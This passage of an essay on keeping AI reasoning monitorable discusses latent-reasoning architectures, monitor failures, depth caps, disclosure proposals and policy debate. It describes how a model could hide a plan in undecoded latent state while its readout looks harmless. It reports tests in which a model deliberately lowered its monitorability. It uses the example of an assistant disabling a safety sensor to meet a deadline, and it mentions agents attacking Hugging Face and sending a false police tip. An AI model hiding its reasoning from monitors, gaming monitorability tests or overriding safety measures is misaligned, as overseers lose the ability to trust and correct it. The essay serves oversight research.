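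Detecting the hint's effect was much easier. GPT-5.4, used as a monitor, correctly classified all 22 test cases, half of which had a changed answer. However, the monitor also had the correct answers, and a rule based only on the model's final answer did equally well. People can therefore monitor a behaviour without knowing whether the reasoning is faithful, and sometimes without any reasoning to read.

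The security experiment shows that monitoring can also fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, DeepSeek-14B's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human grades 42% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common grade would have matched 53%. Across three tested models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

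Two people with the same information agreed moderately well, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15. The jury evidently failed to use some of the evidence in the material, so making the reasoning more faithful might not have helped.

The assistant's text could therefore help an investigator even if it didn't fully explain the decision. If its chain of thought had included "the sensor keeps stopping the robots, so turn it off until noon", that would be strong evidence that the assistant had put the deadline first, even if other factors also influenced the decision. A line such as "nobody is on the floor" would be weaker evidence of innocence, because the assistant could have written it without relying on it.

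How far an investigator can trust either line also depends on how well the model can control what it writes. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, released before Astra, followed instructions about its reasoning in only 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noticed the mistake and then used it four more times. Models like these would have found it hard to deliberately keep a motive out of their text.

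Astra has far more control over its reasoning. As models gain this control, an overseer would lose less if vectors replaced their written reasoning, but only because that text would already have become less reliable.

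## How could readable reasoning be kept, and at what cost?

Developers can try to make hidden reasoning easier to read by attaching a decoder or by training latent steps against written targets. They can also reduce how much reasoning is hidden by limiting the computation between tokens or by using a smaller model that writes more. Each approach has drawbacks, and a company may be unwilling to accept them if its competitors don't.

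### A decoder for the latent steps

A developer could train a side decoder together with a latent-reasoning model to produce a line of text for each hidden step. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) mentions a similar option, training another model to translate the reasoning into text that a monitor can check. The decoder would require extra computation, both to train and to run. The loss of capability may be small, since a jointly trained decoder made no significant overall difference to MuZero's play.

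The readouts become less trustworthy if developers also use them to correct the model. Suppose the decoder on the warehouse assistant produces "switch the sensor off until noon". Reviewers mark this as unacceptable, and the developer adds a penalty for such text to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{readout}}$$

Now split the latent state into two parts, $s = (u, v)$. The decoder uses only $u$, but the next step of reasoning uses both. The penalty on this state's readout then puts no pressure on $v$:

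$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{readout}}}{\partial v} = 0$$

Training can satisfy the penalty by changing $u$ until it decodes as "check the delivery times", while the plan to disable the sensor stays in $v$. The deliveries still leave on time, so the task loss doesn't rise. Removing the plan would also satisfy the penalty, but might make the deliveries late. Training therefore favours the misleading readout. Real vectors don't divide this neatly, but the same thing can happen with any decoder that ignores part of the state.

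A written chain of thought gives some protection against this, because the model reads its own text back and does worse if it leaves out a step it needs. The model doesn't rely on a side decoder's text in this way. Even so, direct training pressure can remove the useful content from a written chain of thought. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues deliberately trained models the size of OpenAI's o4-mini to do this. In one run, they rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, at first mostly because the model wrote much less. Later the length levelled off while monitorability kept falling, and some chains of thought consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel".

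In another run, they penalised any mention of three topics, including cheating on the reward. Only one of their 13 evaluations showed a drop, and it was small. They suspect the topics seldom came up in training. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes the same inconsistency across earlier experiments and proposes a framework for predicting which rewards damage the chain of thought.

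The safest use of a decoder is to fit it to a frozen model and keep its readouts out of the reward. Developers might still use the readouts to find bad training tasks, fix those tasks and train again. Over several generations of models, this could select for models whose faults don't show in the readouts. Korbak and colleagues describe this risk for written reasoning and call it evolutionary pressure.

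Redwood Research predicts that decoders will also become less effective as models get larger. It discusses DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that revises its text in rounds and passes hidden vectors from one round to the next. Google DeepMind researchers could often work out what these vectors encoded. Redwood considers such work worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace written reasoning.

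### Written targets for latent steps

A developer can instead train each latent step to match a written one, as SIM-CoT and HybridAgent do. This requires worked solutions, which people can supply for school maths but not for problems that nobody has solved. It may also reduce the benefit of reasoning in vectors, since it keeps the vectors close to words.

The main weakness, which PLaT's decoder shares, is that a model can learn to produce vectors that decode into the expected steps while it gets its answer another way. The solutions used for training are also unlikely to include misconduct. Thousands of worked delivery schedules would teach a decoder to write about times and routes, but would give it no practice in expressing a plan to disable a sensor.

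The developer could keep the matching term in the loss during later reinforcement learning to stop the vectors from drifting away from their written targets. But the term would penalize a less readable vector even when it worked better and earned more reward.

### A limit on computation between tokens

One advantage of limiting opaque serial depth is that developers can calculate a model's depth before training it. They would still have to choose the limit. By Redwood Research's count, no open model that reasons in writing is deeper than 17,000 gates, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. A cap of 34,000 gates would therefore probably allow all of today's text-reasoning models.

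The cap would also allow a fair amount of hidden reasoning. By Redwood's formula, one pass through a 48-layer model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state is about 4,080 gates deep, so the cap allows eight passes between readable points. That is enough for CODI's six continuous thoughts but not for a thousand. A tighter rule could limit the depth of each new model's hidden reasoning to a small multiple of the depth in its developer's previous model.

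A cap on the length of hidden computation would give up whatever deeper computation would have gained, such as the strong maths results that the Ouro models got from few parameters. It also wouldn't limit how much a model gets done within that length. According to the OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra, AISI measured which maths competition problems models can solve half the time without written reasoning. The limit was problems worth 3.6 minutes of work for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. But if Pachocki is right that Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have done nothing to prevent the increase.

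Developers can also train a model to do several written steps in a single pass without changing its depth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns in a footnote that groups of agents could also share stored attention vectors, which might let them communicate in a form people can't read while adding little depth.

Redwood Research therefore suggests a second measurement, in which a company tests its models on the same tasks with and without written reasoning. If a new training method raised the scores without written reasoning far more than past improvements in overall ability would predict, that would be a sign that the method was moving reasoning out of the text.

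### A smaller model that writes more

A large model does more computation per token than a small one, so more of its reasoning can happen without being written down. A developer could instead run a smaller model for longer and get the same answers with more text to check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with a family of models whose pre-training compute differed by a factor of up to about 100. All the models then went through reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks.

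The team ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that were equally good at three standard tests. To score monitorability, Guan and colleagues multiply two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores $1 \times 0 = 0$, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. One that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.98. The score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare models that do so at very different rates.

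OpenAI found that a smaller model at higher effort could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but used more computation in total. In an invented example, a model with 100 billion parameters might write 1,000 tokens where one with 20 billion writes 8,000. Computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the small model uses 1.6 times as much. With that much computation, the large model could have written 1,600 tokens and given slightly better answers. OpenAI calls this loss of capability a "monitorability tax", describes it as small, and says that companies may have to accept it to deploy later models safely.

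The experiment has limits. OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model was a clear outlier. The tests resembled the training tasks. The comparison also doesn't account for users' waiting time, which could rule out the smaller model for some products.

The exchange is possible only where a smaller model can do the job, so it doesn't help a company that needs its largest model at full effort to solve a problem. The results also come from models released before Astra. They depend on longer reasoning being more informative, and monitors did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths.

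OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", after it had answered. Monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, particularly if it had reasoned little the first time. They gained less from the reply alone. A developer can limit the extra computation by asking only in suspicious cases, but the method would lose most of its value if the model reasoned about the follow-up question in vectors.

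### What developers could disclose

Most proposals for developers begin with measurement. Korbak and colleagues recommend that companies test monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A company that chose an architecture without readable reasoning would explain the choice in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, a company might return to an earlier version of the model, or accept a small fall in exchange for much better alignment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise recommends standard tests with published results in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

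Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether companies should show the full chain of thought to users. Users could report problems, but a company embarrassed by the reports might train the model to write reasoning that looks safe.

In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies disclose more about what happens before release. A company would report the range of opaque serial depths among its general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood includes prototypes partly because a company can abandon an architecture more easily at that stage.

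Redwood suggests that outside reviewers interview employees and give them a way to report false figures, so the reviewers wouldn't need to see the designs. A company could also state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, which reveals less than a count of layers. Redwood concedes that companies would still have to disclose some intellectual property.

Under the same proposal, companies would publish evidence about monitorability and let outside experts examine the unredacted results, for example every six months. One kind of test gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. The model counts as more monitorable if a monitor that reads its reasoning can stop it from completing the harmful task unnoticed. Testers would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then fine-tune the model to hide better. Each company would also publish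 a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability, and say roughly how much research it devotes to architectures that could hide more reasoning.

### Who would set a limit?

After the reports about Astra's looped layers, several people called for companies to commit to keeping reasoning readable, which disclosure alone wouldn't require. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wanted the leading laboratories to agree never to train a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable language model at the largest scale. His colleague Jasmine Wang called for a shared standard against neuralese. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to help write the technical specifications for such a standard.

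Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, proposed shared bounds on monitorability. A bound on measured monitorability could apply to a model like Astra, which still reasons in words and so would not fall under a ban on neuralese.

OpenAI's promise not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" is of Carroll's kind, though it covers only one company. The full sentence, which The Stack quotes, contains the exception "without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", so OpenAI could let monitoring get worse than the limit if it had other evidence that a model behaves well in situations unlike its training. Such evidence might be a good reason to relax the limit, but OpenAI hasn't said how much would be enough.

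A numerical limit would still depend on tests that a model might influence. OpenAI gave Astra impossible coding tasks and prompted it to be either more or less monitorable. Astra could not reveal more about its cheating than usual, but it could reveal less. A model with this ability could pass a test at its normal level of monitorability and become harder to monitor afterwards.

Legal writers have begun to argue that the choice shouldn't be left to developers. In the Lawfare essay *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that scrutiny must not be sacrificed for capability. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department.

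Legal responsibility for the warehouse accident could depend on why the assistant switched off the sensor. If the only record of the decision is a list of vectors, the company can say that nobody knows the reason, and that may be true.

*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* introduces a paper on policy options. That paper concentrates on architectures with no written reasoning, as the most worrying way readable reasoning could be lost. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in September for legislation to establish independent audits of AI laboratories. He compared the public dispute over Astra to arguing about a company's finances on social media without audited accounts.

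Existing rules may help keep reasoning readable, but only indirectly. The Stack points to the EU AI Act's logging requirements for high-risk systems. But a company can log vectors as easily as words, so requiring logs doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the reasoning in them.

### The case against strict limits

A strict limit would rule out harmless uses along with dangerous ones. HybridAgent uses fewer tokens, which would matter a great deal to a company serving millions of users. A few continuous thoughts in a program that only does arithmetic pose little risk. Strict limits could also hinder safety research. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that training a model's reasoning directly could make the model much better aligned. A firm promise to preserve written reasoning in its present form might prevent developers from testing this.

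Competition is a more serious difficulty. A company that charges more to keep its models' reasoning readable may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the unreadable models will be in use anyway. Carroll expects poor monitorability to hold back responsible developers even without a shared limit, because a fault that remains in a model does more harm if the model is more capable. That gives them a reason to accept a shared limit, but does little to restrain a developer who ignores the risk. A shared limit would also need checking, which is easier for depth than for monitorability because depth follows from the model's design, while monitorability depends on the choice of tests and monitors.

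Some people at OpenAI doubt that readable reasoning is worth defending as a principle. Joshua Achiam argued in September that chains of thought were always too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety, and that any strategy that relies on them will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is no reason to break a useful tool early, when no long-term replacement is available. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" predicted that within a year, monitors based on a model's internal activity would match or beat those that read its text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted it, and added that such monitors might do better only because the text had become worthless.

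Achiam's argument is a good reason not to depend on text alone. OpenAI also said Astra's results underscored the need for ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. But the argument doesn't show that limits are pointless in the meantime. Weeks earlier, investigators had used written reasoning to work out why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody has shown that a probe or a decoder could have revealed as much. A limit that expires or comes up for review would address much of Achiam's objection, since developers could drop it once a replacement was shown to work.

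### What developers had adopted by December 2026

Few of these measures had gone beyond proposals or research by December 2026, and the clearest examples of adoption come from OpenAI.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitorability tests in system cards | OpenAI publishes them |
| Monitorability as a factor in decisions | OpenAI says it tests during training and before deployment |
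| A limit on further decline | OpenAI has promised one without giving a figure |
| Independently checked depth figures | A proposal; Pachocki has given a rough comparison with GPT-4 |
| A commitment across laboratories | A proposal |
| A legal duty to keep reasoning readable | A proposal |
| Smaller models with longer reasoning | OpenAI has tested the trade-off and says it may become necessary |
| Decoders and written targets for latent steps | Researchers have tried them on small and medium-sized models |

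Outside checks on OpenAI's tests have been limited. For the Astra system card, AISI ran four tests in a short time, none of them with the model acting as an agent. OpenAI reports that AISI made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall. AISI also found that the interface through which users reach the model didn't always supply summaries of its reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long simulated hacking tasks. Outsiders can check a model's readable reasoning only if the company lets them see it.
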